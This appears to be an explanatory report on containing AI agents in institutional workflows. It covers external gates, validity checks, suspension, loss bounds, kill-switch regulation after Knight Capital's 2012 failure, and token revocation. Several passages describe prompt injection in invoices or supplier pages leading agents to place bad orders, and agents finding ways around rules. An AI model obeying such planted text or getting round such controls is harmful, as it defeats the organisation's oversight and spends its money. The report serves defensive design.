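# Suspension, tool-validity and agent-validity checks for AI agents in institutional workflows

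## The three checks and how they limit harm

An AI agent is software built on a language model that chooses its own steps and carries them out through tools. A tool is any program, interface or service the agent calls to read or change something outside itself, such as a supplier database, an email account or a bank's payment service. Banks, insurers, hospitals and public bodies now let agents take steps in their institutional workflows, which are sequences of steps with rules on who may take each one and on what evidence. An agent that can pay an invoice can also pay it wrongly, many times and very quickly. The organisation therefore needs to be able to stop the agent, and to detect when the agent or one of its tools has changed since approval.

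A suspended agent keeps its record and identity but is not allowed to act until someone restores it. A tool-validity check establishes whether a tool is still the approved version, comes from the approved supplier, and is permitted for this use. An agent-validity check establishes whether the agent is registered, has a current owner and permission, and has not changed in ways that would need a new approval. None of the three establishes whether a particular payment is correct, but together with limits on the number and size of payments, they let an organisation estimate in advance the most it can lose before a stop takes effect.

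### An agent that pays invoices

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security staff, compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, and pauses if anything looks odd. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses tools as it works and continues when information is missing. In the guide's example, an invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be fine, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do.

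*MasDrift* (2026), a test of whether systems of several agents keep to the authority people gave them, includes a full set of permissions for a workflow of this kind. It divides twelve tools into three groups. The agent may use six from the start, which let it read the queue of pending payments, fetch purchase orders, fetch records of goods received, check for anomalies, draft a batch of payments and ask the user questions. It may use four more only after the user approves the batch, to issue the payments, email the suppliers, update the queue and post to the general ledger. It may not use the last two, a policy manual search and a page of team announcements, because the task does not need them.

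Suppose an agent has worked through the first group, the user has approved the batch, and the agent proposes to pay a supplier $1,800. The proposal is a short structured message naming the payment tool, the account, the amount and the invoice. It goes to a gate, a check outside the agent that every consequential action must pass before it takes effect. The gate looks up the agent's state in a register. It compares the agent's current configuration, owner and permission with the approved entry, then does the same for the payment tool's version and supplier. It also applies the ordinary limits on amount and frequency. If everything passes, the gate releases the payment to the bank. The bank accepts the payment and completes it some time later, and the gate can no longer control it in the meantime. If someone orders a stop during that interval, the payment is an in-flight action, meaning one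 that another system has accepted but not yet completed.

*Provable Compliance* (2026) describes a similar design. Its procurement agent receives a session credential that lets it review invoices and propose payments, but the system rejects that credential as authority to pay. The agent's limits are $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. For a payment of $3,800, the system makes a separate decision on that exact transaction, reserves part of the allowance and issues a single-use credential. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security design for agents that run computing infrastructure, similarly ties human approval to the exact call. The approval expires and carries a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the tool's name and the request details), so nobody can reuse it for a different action.

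### Why the gate stands outside the agent

Many organisations will also write the rules into the agent's instructions, which is simpler, but *Agent Safety is a Box* gives the main reason not to rely on that. Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, defines an agent there as something that runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal. People buy agents because they find ways around obstacles that would halt ordinary software, and the same flexibility can lead an agent around a rule in its instructions. The gate applies its rules however the agent behaves, so if it accepts refunds only below 500, no wording in a customer's email will produce a refund of 5,000.

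An attacker can put an instruction in an invoice or on a supplier's web page, and an agent that reads it may follow it, because language models do not reliably separate text they should process from text they should obey. This technique is known as prompt injection. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, accept that training makes models propose fewer unauthorised actions. But they treat training as only a first filter, because it does not always work and leaves no record of a decision that an auditor could inspect.

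It is less clear where outside the agent the gate should sit. Surapani and colleagues describe six positions, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that carries out the action. A check near the model has plenty of information about the task but is easier to bypass, while one at the service is hard to bypass but may receive no information except a valid credential. OpenAI advises putting controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For payments, this favors a gate directly in front of the payment service, with the bank's own limits behind it. Wherever it sits, the gate protects only the routes that pass through it. An agent that also holds a password for the bank's website, for example, has a second route that the gate doesn't control. Brooker's design addresses this problem by having the network carry the agent's traffic only to the gateway.

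A check at login establishes who is calling at that moment, which is not enough for a long task. An agent that logs in at nine in the morning to pay a week's invoices may still be running at four in the afternoon. By then its owner may have left the company, the supplier of the payment tool may have shipped an update, or a security officer may have suspended the agent. Approvals can also go out of date. Surapani and colleagues point out that a call that was proper as the first step of a task may be improper as the fiftieth, even though the agent's credential has not expired. They also warn against requiring too many approvals, because people who have to approve everything begin to approve without reading. That warning does not apply to an automatic look-up in a register, which adds very little overhead when the agent pays one invoice every minute or two, so there is no good reason to skip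 it.

### Four states and one rule

Surapani and colleagues give an agent four possible states: registered, active, suspended and retired. A registered agent has an identity, an owner and a list of permitted tools on record, but may not act until it becomes active. A suspended agent keeps its identity and history but may not act unless someone with the authority to do so reactivates it. A retired agent will not act again, but its record remains for auditors. The reason for the four states is mostly practical: if an agent could only be present or deleted, staff could stop it only by destroying the record they need to find out what it did.

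Suspension also differs from revocation, which withdraws a permission or credential. Someone must reissue it before the agent can use it again. OpenAI treats stopping work and revoking authority as separate operations. Ending a task may leave a token usable in another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work already under way.

The gate's rule is a conjunction, a set of conditions that must all hold together. For an action at time *t*:

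$$\text{allow}(t)\ \text{only if}\ \ \text{agent active}(t)\ \wedge\ \text{agent valid}(t)\ \wedge\ \text{tool valid}(t)$$

All three conditions must hold for a call to go through. The gate refuses a valid agent calling an altered payment tool, just as it refuses a suspended agent calling a valid tool. The time *t* matters as much as the conditions, because a gate that reads an old copy of the register applies outdated rules.

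Each condition needs a record to compare against. For the agent, Surapani and colleagues would register the model, the standing instructions, the memory and information sources, the permitted tools and the points at which a human must approve. For a tool, they would bind permission to its identity, version, source registry and a hash of its schema, the formal description of what the tool accepts and returns. The schema is included because a supplier can add a function without the customer installing anything, so a connector that could only read invoices may become able to change bank details.

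*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) presents a gate rule of this form as working code. The rule starts from "deny" and allows an action only if the agent's identity, the authority that a named person has granted it, the tool, the type of action, the destination and the remaining budget all pass. When an agent delegates part of its authority to another agent or service, the recipient gets no right to a tool that the delegating agent did not have. The gate can also send an action to a person for review, and often does. In a test of 84 combinations of action, value and source of instruction, it allowed 7 outright, sent 42 for review and denied 35.

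The worked example also shows how little valid credentials prove. A procurement agent places forty bad orders after following an instruction on a supplier's catalogue page. Its identity is genuine, its role permits ordering and it reads only data it may read, so every access check passes. If the agent is active and neither it nor the ordering tool has changed, the three checks also allow all forty orders. The harm is then limited only by how many orders the agent can place, and how large they can be, before somebody stops it.

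### Failing closed and failing open

The register will eventually be down when a payment arrives, leaving the gate unable to complete a check. The gate can then either refuse the action, which is called failing closed, or allow it, which is called failing open. A rule that denies by default fails closed almost automatically, because a missing answer leaves a condition unmet.

Failing closed is usually right for payments. A supplier can wait an hour, but if the gate fails open, an attacker can disable the register and then send payments. A design that looks strict can also fail open. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) discusses systems that contact every agent and treat a revocation as complete only after each one confirms. A single offline agent can make the process hang or fail open. A gate that reads the agent's state directly does not need the agent's confirmation.

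Refusing an action can also cause harm, and in a hospital it may be more dangerous than allowing the action. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) tries to account for both risks in a simulated refund desk by charging for wrongful refunds and for rejecting valid claims. Without the second charge, a gate that blocked everything would score best. The average loss was $302 with no restrictions, $52 at a looser setting that released 63% of the agent's authority, and $13 at a strict setting that released a fifth. The strict setting had the lowest loss even with the charge for refusals, which suggests that this charge was small. An organisation would have to use its own figures for late fees and lost customers, and would probably reach different answers for different actions. For example, it might let an agent read an internal invoice during an outage but not pay it.

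### The bound on loss

The most that a misbehaving agent can pay out before it stops depends on how fast it may pay, how much each payment may carry, and how long the stop takes:

$$E = r \times v \times (t_{\text{detection}} + t_{\text{decision}} + t_{\text{stop}}) + q \times v$$

Here *r* is the maximum action rate the gate enforces, *v* is the maximum value per action and *q* is the number of in-flight actions. Detection time runs from the first wrong payment to the alarm, and decision time runs from the alarm to the order to stop. The stop delay, $t_{\text{stop}}$, runs from that order until no system will accept a new action by the agent.

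In an invented example, the gate allows 40 payments an hour of up to $2,500 each. Detection takes 10 minutes, the decision 5 and the stop 15, and 6 payments are in flight. In those 30 minutes, 20 payments worth up to $50,000 can pass the gate, and the in-flight payments add up to $15,000, so the bound is $65,000. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time.

| Change (all figures invented) | Time until no new payment can pass | Bound on loss |
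|---|---|---|
| None | 30 minutes | $65,000 |
| Stop delay cut from 15 minutes to 1 | 16 minutes | about $41,700 |
| Detection cut from 10 minutes to 1 | 21 minutes | $50,000 |
| Payment limit halved to $1,250 | 30 minutes | $32,500 |

Suspension shortens the stop delay, while the validity checks act earlier. If the payment tool's version no longer matches the register, the gate refuses the first call, so that fault involves almost no detection or decision time. If the tool looks the same but someone has learned that its supplier is compromised, a person still has to withdraw it, and the delay continues until they do. Simply halving the payment limit reduces harm more in this example than either of the faster responses.

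Parakhin's paper contains the published bound most similar to this one. It multiplies an agent's speed by the time a revocation takes to reach it, which gives a limit in operations rather than money. In his simulation, an agent performs 100 operations per unit of time. Waiting 60 units for its credential to expire permits 6,000 unauthorised operations, and a revocation message that takes 5 units to arrive permits 500. A credential limited to 50 uses permits 50, however fast the agent runs. For a payment agent, a use-limited credential would cap the payments made during the stop delay. It would not cap payments made during detection or decision time, because the agent can obtain new credentials until someone orders the stop.

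The bound rests on several assumptions, and some are easy to get wrong.

The gate must enforce *r* over short intervals. A counter that allows 40 payments per clock hour and resets on the hour can let through 40 at 9:59 and another 40 at 10:00, a total of $200,000 in two minutes, even though the rule sounds identical to the one in the example. Spacing payments at least 90 seconds apart avoids this. The limit must also cover everything that acts on the agent's authority, since ten helper agents with separate allowances would raise the bound tenfold. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* sets such budgets on tool calls, changes and spending, and adds a circuit breaker that halts an agent after repeated failures and hands the matter to a person. The design mainly targets runaway loops, which the paper rates as the most likely harm in practice because they need no attacker.

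All three times must be worst-case figures, and detection time is the most uncertain. An alarm may go off within ten minutes if an agent pays the same invoice twenty times, but a fraud made of plausible invoices could go unnoticed for a week. If the agent runs day and night at the same rate, a week's detection time allows about $16.8 million in harm, and cutting the time to stop it from fifteen minutes to one would barely reduce that total.

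The second term is partly a safety margin. A wrong payment in flight when the order comes has already passed the gate, so the first term includes it if the clock started with the first wrong payment. In practice, an organisation may only be able to start the clock when the first wrong payment completes and appears in an account. Others will have passed the gate by then, and the second term covers them, provided that *q* is the largest number that can be in flight at once.

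*E* is also a gross figure. It treats every payment in the window as wrong and as large as the limit allows, and it subtracts nothing for money that the bank recovers. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong payments in the same gross way, and shows that the kind of limit matters as well as its size. In its example, an agent must make four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units, and may switch any one of them to a second approved recipient. A cap on the total amount switched must be at least 12 to let the agent switch the largest payout. But a cap of 12 also lets a hijacked agent switch all three small payouts. If only the large payout should have been switched, all 24 units go to the wrong recipients. Limiting the number of switches to one reduces the worst case to 16 units. No rule can reduce it further without trustworthy information about which switch was correct.

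### Where the bound fails

The formula works when harm grows with the number and value of actions, but harm from a data leak does not grow that way. One call to a customer database may return a single address or the whole file, and the call has no dollar value for the gate to limit. Stopping the agent a minute later does not bring the data back. Parakhin acknowledges both problems with his own bound. It limits how many operations an agent performs but not what they do, so an attacker can use the allowance for the most harmful ones. An agent that has read 50 records also keeps what it read after losing its credential.

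Some payments also escape it. The subscription renewal in OpenAI's example might cost very little and still commit the company to a contract. An agent that changes a supplier's bank details moves no money, but every later payment to that supplier, by any person or system, goes to the wrong account, and suspending the agent does not correct the entry.

For such actions, the most useful measure is probably what OpenAI calls the maximum completed effect, the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. Limiting that effect for the invoice agent would mean capping how many records one call can return, closing every route by which the agent could send them outside the organization, and requiring a second person to approve any change of bank details. These limits must be in place before the first call, because even a faster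 stop would come too late.

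## Stopping automated traders: Knight Capital and the rules on kill switches

Brokers and trading firms have for many years let software send orders to stock exchanges without a person approving each one, and regulators in the United States and Europe have written detailed rules on how to limit and stop such software. Most of these programs follow instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, and they are not AI agents because they contain no language model and choose no tools. But they act on their own, spend money and work faster than anyone can watch them, so their failures are useful evidence of how a stop works in practice.

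One of the best-documented automated trading failures occurred on 1 August 2012 at Knight Capital Americas, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, published its findings in the order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings. The fault lay in ordinary code, not an AI agent, and some of that code had been out of use for nine years.

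### Forty-five minutes of trading

Knight's order router, SMARS, received orders from other parts of the firm ("parent" orders), split them into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. In July 2012 Knight changed SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Knight also reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting in each order) that had once switched on Power Peg. It intended a "yes" to start the new function once the old code was gone.

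By then Power Peg had a fault that nobody had noticed. It originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. If anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders however many shares it had already traded.

Staff installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. On 1 August, between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". The e-mails gave Knight a chance to find the fault before it lost any money, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them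 when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly and the eighth started Power Peg. Over about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 parent orders into millions of child orders, which produced about 4 million completed trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned and would have to buy the shares back. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. Other investors were affected too. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

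The attempted repair made the problem worse. Staff looked for the cause while SMARS was still connected to the market, and they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, a sensible first step when a new release malfunctions. Incoming orders still carried the reused flag, so those seven servers now started Power Peg as well.

### Which delay cost the most

The bound on loss in the previous section separates the time to detect a fault, the time to decide on a stop and the time for the stop to take effect. The SEC did not divide Knight's 45 minutes this way, so any division is an inference, but the decision probably took most of that time.

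At the market open, senior staff saw a large volume of positions building up in an internal account, the 33 Account. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account also held positions from other sources. The monitoring tool fell behind when trading was heavy, sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. Some of that confusion could count as detection time, but staff seem to have spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause, not waiting for a stop to take effect. Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC concluded that its technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The order does not record how long the disconnection took once someone had decided on it.

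The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting SMARS after five minutes, with the cause still unknown, would have limited it to around $50 million. The real figure might have been lower, because the failed repair probably increased the rate of trading later on and a smaller position is easier to sell. Disconnecting would have delayed customers' orders, and SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, but the delay is very unlikely to have cost Knight anything close to $10 million a minute.

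An automatic limit would have worked far better than a quick decision. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the 33 Account, but exceeding it did not block any orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a limit that blocked orders would have stopped the trading almost immediately. One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit.

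A version check could have prevented the entire loss. The eighth server was not running the approved release, so a gate that compared each server's code with the approved release would have blocked that server's first order. The gate would also have blocked orders from the other seven servers after the failed repair, unless staff had changed the approved version in the register at the same time. They might well have done so if they believed they were restoring a safe version.

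### Checks before an order reaches the market

A rule meant to prevent this kind of failure had been in force for about a year when Knight's router failed. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or similar venue, including those that let customers trade through the broker's connection.

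Before an order enters the market, the broker's controls must block it if it would take a customer, or the firm as a whole, past a preset credit or capital threshold. They must also block erroneous orders by rejecting any that fall outside set price or size limits, individually or over a short period, or that appear to be duplicates. Knight's monitoring tool could not meet this requirement because it counted positions only after the trades took place.

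The position of these checks in the chain also matters. Knight had controls in the systems that passed orders to SMARS, but the 212 parent orders were genuine, and the error arose later, inside SMARS. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking an adequate check immediately before SMARS sent orders to the market, such as a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. This supports OpenAI's advice, in the previous section, to put controls as close as possible to the effect they limit.

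The broker whose connection carries the orders must control the checks, even when a customer's software generates the orders. Otherwise a customer could loosen the limits on its own trading, at the broker's risk. According to the National Law Review's summary of 2014 guidance, SEC staff allow an exception: a broker may hand control of specific regulatory checks to a customer that is also a broker, but only if that customer is better placed to carry them out and is not trading for its own account. Under the same principle, a department running an AI invoice agent would not be able to raise the agent's payment limit.

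Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3% of what it lost in the market. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

### What the EU kill function cancels

The European Union's equivalent is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which covers investment firms that use trading algorithms. Article 12, on "kill functionality", requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it is connected to. An unexecuted order is one that a venue has accepted but not yet matched with a buyer or seller. The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order. Without that information, it could not cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders.

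In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, responded to firms that had asked whether the rule required a single button for everything. A firm with several trading systems may instead combine switches and written procedures, as long as one decision can lead to the immediate withdrawal of all orders or any subset of them.

The kill function can cancel open orders but not completed trades, so the firm keeps any positions it has already taken. If the faulty algorithm is still running, it may also fill the order book again within moments. For an AI agent, the kill function corresponds to recalling in-flight actions, and a firm also needs suspension to prevent further ones. At Knight, SMARS was completing about 1,500 trades a second, so a kill function on its own would probably have cancelled very little, and the positions worth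 more than $6 billion would have remained.

Other articles of the European Commission's regulation cover what the kill function leaves out. Article 14 requires firms to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm and managing any remaining orders and positions. The shutdown must not itself create disorderly trading, as it could if a firm tried to sell several billion dollars of shares at once.

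Article 15 contains the control that most resembles suspension. The firm must limit how many times an algorithmic strategy can execute. The system disables itself at that limit, without anyone having to notice a fault or decide to act, and stays off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. The same article sets limits on the price, value, size and number of orders. Every order counts towards these limits as soon as the firm sends it, whereas Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders.

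Under Article 16, the trader in charge and an independent risk function must both monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds of the event. But the firm only has to act on an alert "as soon as possible". The regulation sets no time limit for deciding what to do, and delay in making that decision probably caused most of the damage at Knight.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to have kill functions as well. A venue must be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders at the member's request if the member cannot cancel them itself for technical reasons. It must also be able to cancel them when its order book contains erroneous duplicate orders, or after the market operator or a regulator has ordered a suspension.

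### Testing, annual review and AI

A firm in the EU must test a trading algorithm away from live trading before deploying it or changing it substantially, and a person designated by senior management must authorise the release. The firm sets limits in advance on the number of instruments, orders and venues the algorithm may use. It records the date and nature of each material change to the software, who made the change and who approved it.

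Every year the firm's risk function reviews all of this in a validation report, which goes to internal audit and needs senior management's approval. The firm must also check that its systems can handle twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months, and test its arrangements for a shutdown. The American rule also requires an annual review, and the chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

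Knight's case shows that such a review may achieve little. According to the SEC, Knight largely used its first assessment under the American rule to list its existing controls and confirm that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly generated quotes from leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight tightened the controls on that system without asking whether others could also send erroneous orders. The chief executive's certificate was also defective, because a drafting error limited it to certifying that the firm had "processes" to comply.

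More recent evidence comes from the UK, where much the same requirements apply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British markets regulator, examined ten firms that trade with their own money in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). All ten had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, and many blocked faulty orders at an internal gateway. Record-keeping was less consistent. Some firms had not clearly documented what counted as a material change, and some inventories did not list who was approved to operate an algorithm. Firms that bought algorithms from a supplier relied on the supplier's simulation tests. The FCA published no findings on how quickly the firms could stop an algorithm.

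ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) is the main recent statement on AI in this field, though it is non-binding guidance. Neither the EU's main directive on securities trading nor Regulation 2017/589 specifically addresses AI, so ESMA works from the existing duties. It advises firms to consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. A firm that uses an outside supplier's algorithms must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. AI-based trading is not currently on the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which is subject to annual review.

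ESMA has also found that some firms use AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals. Conventional software then turns these signals into orders, often with no person in between. ESMA wants firms to consider the signals when they set their limits. This arrangement is quite similar to an AI agent behind a gate, because a less predictable system proposes an action and a conventional program can block it.

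The briefing also covers the fault that caused Knight's failure. In ESMA's view, firms should check both the size of each child order and the total of all the child orders against the parent order, so that an algorithm caught in a loop cannot exceed the parent order. ESMA wrote this more than thirteen years after Knight's failure, following a review that found firms' practices on such controls differed and were "not always robust".

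### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

A gate for an invoice agent could use that cumulative check almost unchanged. The invoice takes the place of the parent order, and the gate blocks any payment that would bring the total paid above the amount due. This works because a payment, like an order, has its amount, recipient and reference in fixed fields. The check cannot detect whether an e-mail to a supplier commits the company to a contract, because what matters in an e-mail is usually in the text rather than in its fixed fields.

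Stock orders also pass through a small number of venues, each of which can cancel an order that has not yet executed. An AI agent might use a bank's payment service, an e-mail account, a supplier's website and an internal database within an hour. A gate can refuse new calls to all of them, but actions already under way have no general equivalent of the cancel instruction that every exchange accepts. The services' records also may not identify which agent made a request. If the agent uses an employee's login, the records will show only the employee, and the organisation will have trouble finding the actions it needs to reverse.

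Even the actions that went through are easier to undo in a stock market. Knight could sell the shares it had bought by mistake and buy back those it had sold, because other investors would trade with it at some price. The price was terrible, but the damage could be measured in money. The data leak in the previous section can't be undone this way.

AI agents are easier to control than automated traders in one respect, because they act more slowly. The invoice agent in the previous section makes at most 40 payments an hour, so if staff take five minutes to decide whether to suspend it, at most three or four payments go through. The same delay at Knight allowed several hundred thousand trades. A person can also approve an unusual payment before it is sent, which would be impossible at 1,500 trades a second. This advantage shrinks if an organisation runs hundreds of agents at once. Knight's staff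 had minutes to act and spent them diagnosing the problem, so even an organisation with slower software would do well to instruct its staff to suspend first and look for the cause afterwards.

The testing rules are harder to apply to AI agents than the limits are. Power Peg would have failed in the same way whenever an order activated it, so a test in 2005 could have found the fault and a version check in 2012 could have caught the wrong code. An AI agent can pass every test and still be manipulated by a prompt injection the next day, and a stress test at twice the normal volume would not reveal that weakness.

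## Suspending an agent and the work it has started

An order to suspend an AI agent can stop it from obtaining new credentials, cancel those it holds, end the running program, cut that program off from the network, and prevent anyone from restarting it. Vendors' "suspend", "disable" and "kill" buttons do some of these things but not others. An organisation that tells its staff to suspend first and investigate afterwards needs to know in advance what the button leaves running.

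### What the products switch off

According to *Agent Lifecycle*, by the software company GDP Labs, its system refuses any new delegation to a suspended agent, but the tokens the agent already holds stay valid until they expire. (A token is a digital pass that software presents with each request.) The same is true after staff "revoke" an agent, which bans it permanently. GDP Labs also calls this a kill switch, but in the first minutes of an incident it stops no more than a suspension would.

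The invoice agent in the first section could make 40 payments an hour of up to $2,500 each. If its token lasts an hour and the payment service checks nothing else, the agent could pay out another $100,000 after the order to stop. GDP Labs recommends short token lifetimes for this reason.

Microsoft's controls are mainly in Entra, its service for managing the identities of people and software. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* explains that when an administrator disables an agent there, the agent can no longer receive tokens or log in, but its identity and records remain. The instructions do not cover tokens the agent already has, so a customer should test how long those keep working before relying on this control. An administrator can also disable every agent built from the same template at once. Microsoft gives the example of a company with separate sales assistants for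 North America, South America and several other markets.

The widest control blocks logins by every agent in the organisation, and Microsoft suggests it as a temporary measure during an incident. Microsoft recommends first running the block in a mode that only reports its likely effects. There will be no time for this trial during an emergency, so organisations have to run it beforehand. Earlier versions of Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may have registered agents as ordinary applications, and a block on agent identities would probably miss them. Microsoft also warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents under generic application identities, which are harder to recognise.

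A block can also apply to one product but not to related ones. Microsoft let administrators block SharePoint agents from Copilot Chat, its chat assistant, but the block had no effect in OneDrive, SharePoint or Teams, according to Microsoft's *Manage SharePoint agents in Copilot Control System*.

According to the trade publication DQ Channels, the security company CrowdStrike claims that its AI Kill Switch stops an agent at a gateway, blocks it from restarting on computers an administrator selects, and cuts its access to the corporate network. CrowdStrike plans to add a way to end the program on the computer itself. The reported claims do not mention credentials, so a copy of the agent's token on another machine or at a supplier might keep working.

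Microsoft (2026) makes a narrower claim about agents on employees' own computers. It announced that customers in an early-access programme could block "common ways" of running OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Windows devices, which suggests that less common ways are not blocked.

GDP Labs and Microsoft both make restarting an agent harder than stopping it. GDP Labs leaves reactivation out of the interface that staff use to suspend agents, to prevent accidents. At Microsoft, a sponsor (the employee responsible for an agent's business use) cannot re-enable a disabled agent. Entra Diff's *Manage Agent Identities End User* (2026), a record of changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that an owner or administrator has to do it.

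The table sets out what the vendors document or claim. A dash means that they do not mention the point.

| Control | New credentials | Credentials already issued | Running program | Network access | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP Labs, suspension | Refuses new delegations | Valid until expiry | – | – | Requires access to the underlying provider |
| Microsoft Entra, disabling | Refuses new tokens | – | – | – | Requires an owner or administrator |
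| CrowdStrike, kill switch | – | – | Stops it at the gateway | Cuts it off from the company network | Blocks it on selected computers |

An organisation could combine an identity control with one that stops the program. But none of these vendors claims to cancel the tokens an agent already holds, and those tokens often determine how long the stop takes.

### How long an issued token keeps working

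Many online services use OAuth, a standard that separates the issuer of a token from the service that accepts it. The agent typically receives an access token, which it shows to the service, and a refresh token, which it exchanges for new access tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) describes how a program can cancel either token. How soon the cancellation takes effect depends on how the service checks tokens.

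In the simplest design, the access token is self-contained. It carries the agent's permissions, an expiry time and the issuer's signature, which the service checks without contacting the issuer. API Evangelist (2026), a blog about software interfaces, points out that the signature proves only that a trusted issuer once issued the token. The issuer may since have withdrawn the permissions, and the service cannot detect this. The stop delay can therefore last until the token expires.

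Shorter access token lifetimes reduce that delay. Cutting them from an hour to five minutes would reduce the amount the invoice agent could pay after the order from about $100,000 to $10,000. But each agent would need twelve tokens an hour instead of one, and an outage of more than five minutes at the issuer would stop every agent. Staff must also cancel the refresh token, or the agent will obtain another access token. The standard requires issuers to support cancelling refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer supports only the required cancellation, the current access token will work until it expires.

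A service can instead ask the issuer whether the token is still valid each time the agent presents it, which engineers call introspection. A cancelled token then fails at the next request, after a short delay while the cancellation reaches all the issuer's servers. If the service stores each answer for ten minutes to save time, a suspended agent can keep working for ten minutes. Introspection also adds a message to every action and makes each one depend on the issuer. If the issuer is down, the service has to either refuse the agent's requests (fail closed) or accept them unchecked (fail open).

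That extra message may be a burden for a search service that answers thousands of requests a second, and Lodderstedt and colleagues leave the choice to each provider's risk analysis. For payments, the message seems clearly worth sending, and the gate described in the first section already works this way.

The issuer can also send each service a notice when it withdraws an agent's access. The OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, approved specifications for such notices on 2 September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, *Shared Signals Working Group*). The Shared Signals Framework covers how notices are delivered. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) covers their content and defines eight types, which may concern "human or robotic users". The most relevant type, "session revoked", means that the service should treat a particular period of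 access as over. No type is specific to suspending an agent, so the service will learn that the stop is temporary only if the sender says so in an optional field for reasons.

The new standards still involve some delay, although OpenID Foundation (2025) describes them as real-time. *SGNL welcomes the publication of the final Shared Signals and CAEP specifications!* (Tulshibagwale, 2025) describes delivery as asynchronous, meaning the sender does not wait for the service to act. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, the sender can push each notice to the service, or the service can collect notices at intervals. A service that collects them every five minutes may act five minutes late. In CAEP's sample, the notice is created 168 seconds after the session ends. The sample is only an illustration, but a delay that long would give the invoice agent time to make about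 two more payments.

Pushed notices avoid a query at each use, but every service has to build a receiver, agree with each issuer on the types of notice, and watch for lost notices. The specification also describes reducing access as something receivers "can" do, so a buyer should ask what a service does when a notice arrives. The OpenID Foundation's draft *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for services that exchange these notices. A lost notice leaves the token valid, so short token lifetimes are still a useful backstop.

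Staff also need a way to start the cancellation. Under OAuth's standard procedure, the request must come from the program that was issued the token, which suits a program cancelling its own tokens better than a security officer trying to stop that program. The issuer also returns the same success code for an invalid token as for a cancelled one, so a request with a mistyped token can appear to succeed while the agent keeps its access. In the draft *Global Token Revocation*, Parecki (2026) proposes letting a security tool ask an issuer to cancel all of a user's tokens at once, but this is not yet an adopted standard.

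### Work that carries on without the agent

Cancelling a token takes effect only when the token is next presented. An agent that has run for several hours may have given tasks to other agents, queued messages, set timers and made reservations with suppliers, and this work can continue after the agent has stopped. Those other agents, for example, may hold their own tokens, which under GDP Labs' rules would last until they expired even if staff permanently banned the parent agent.

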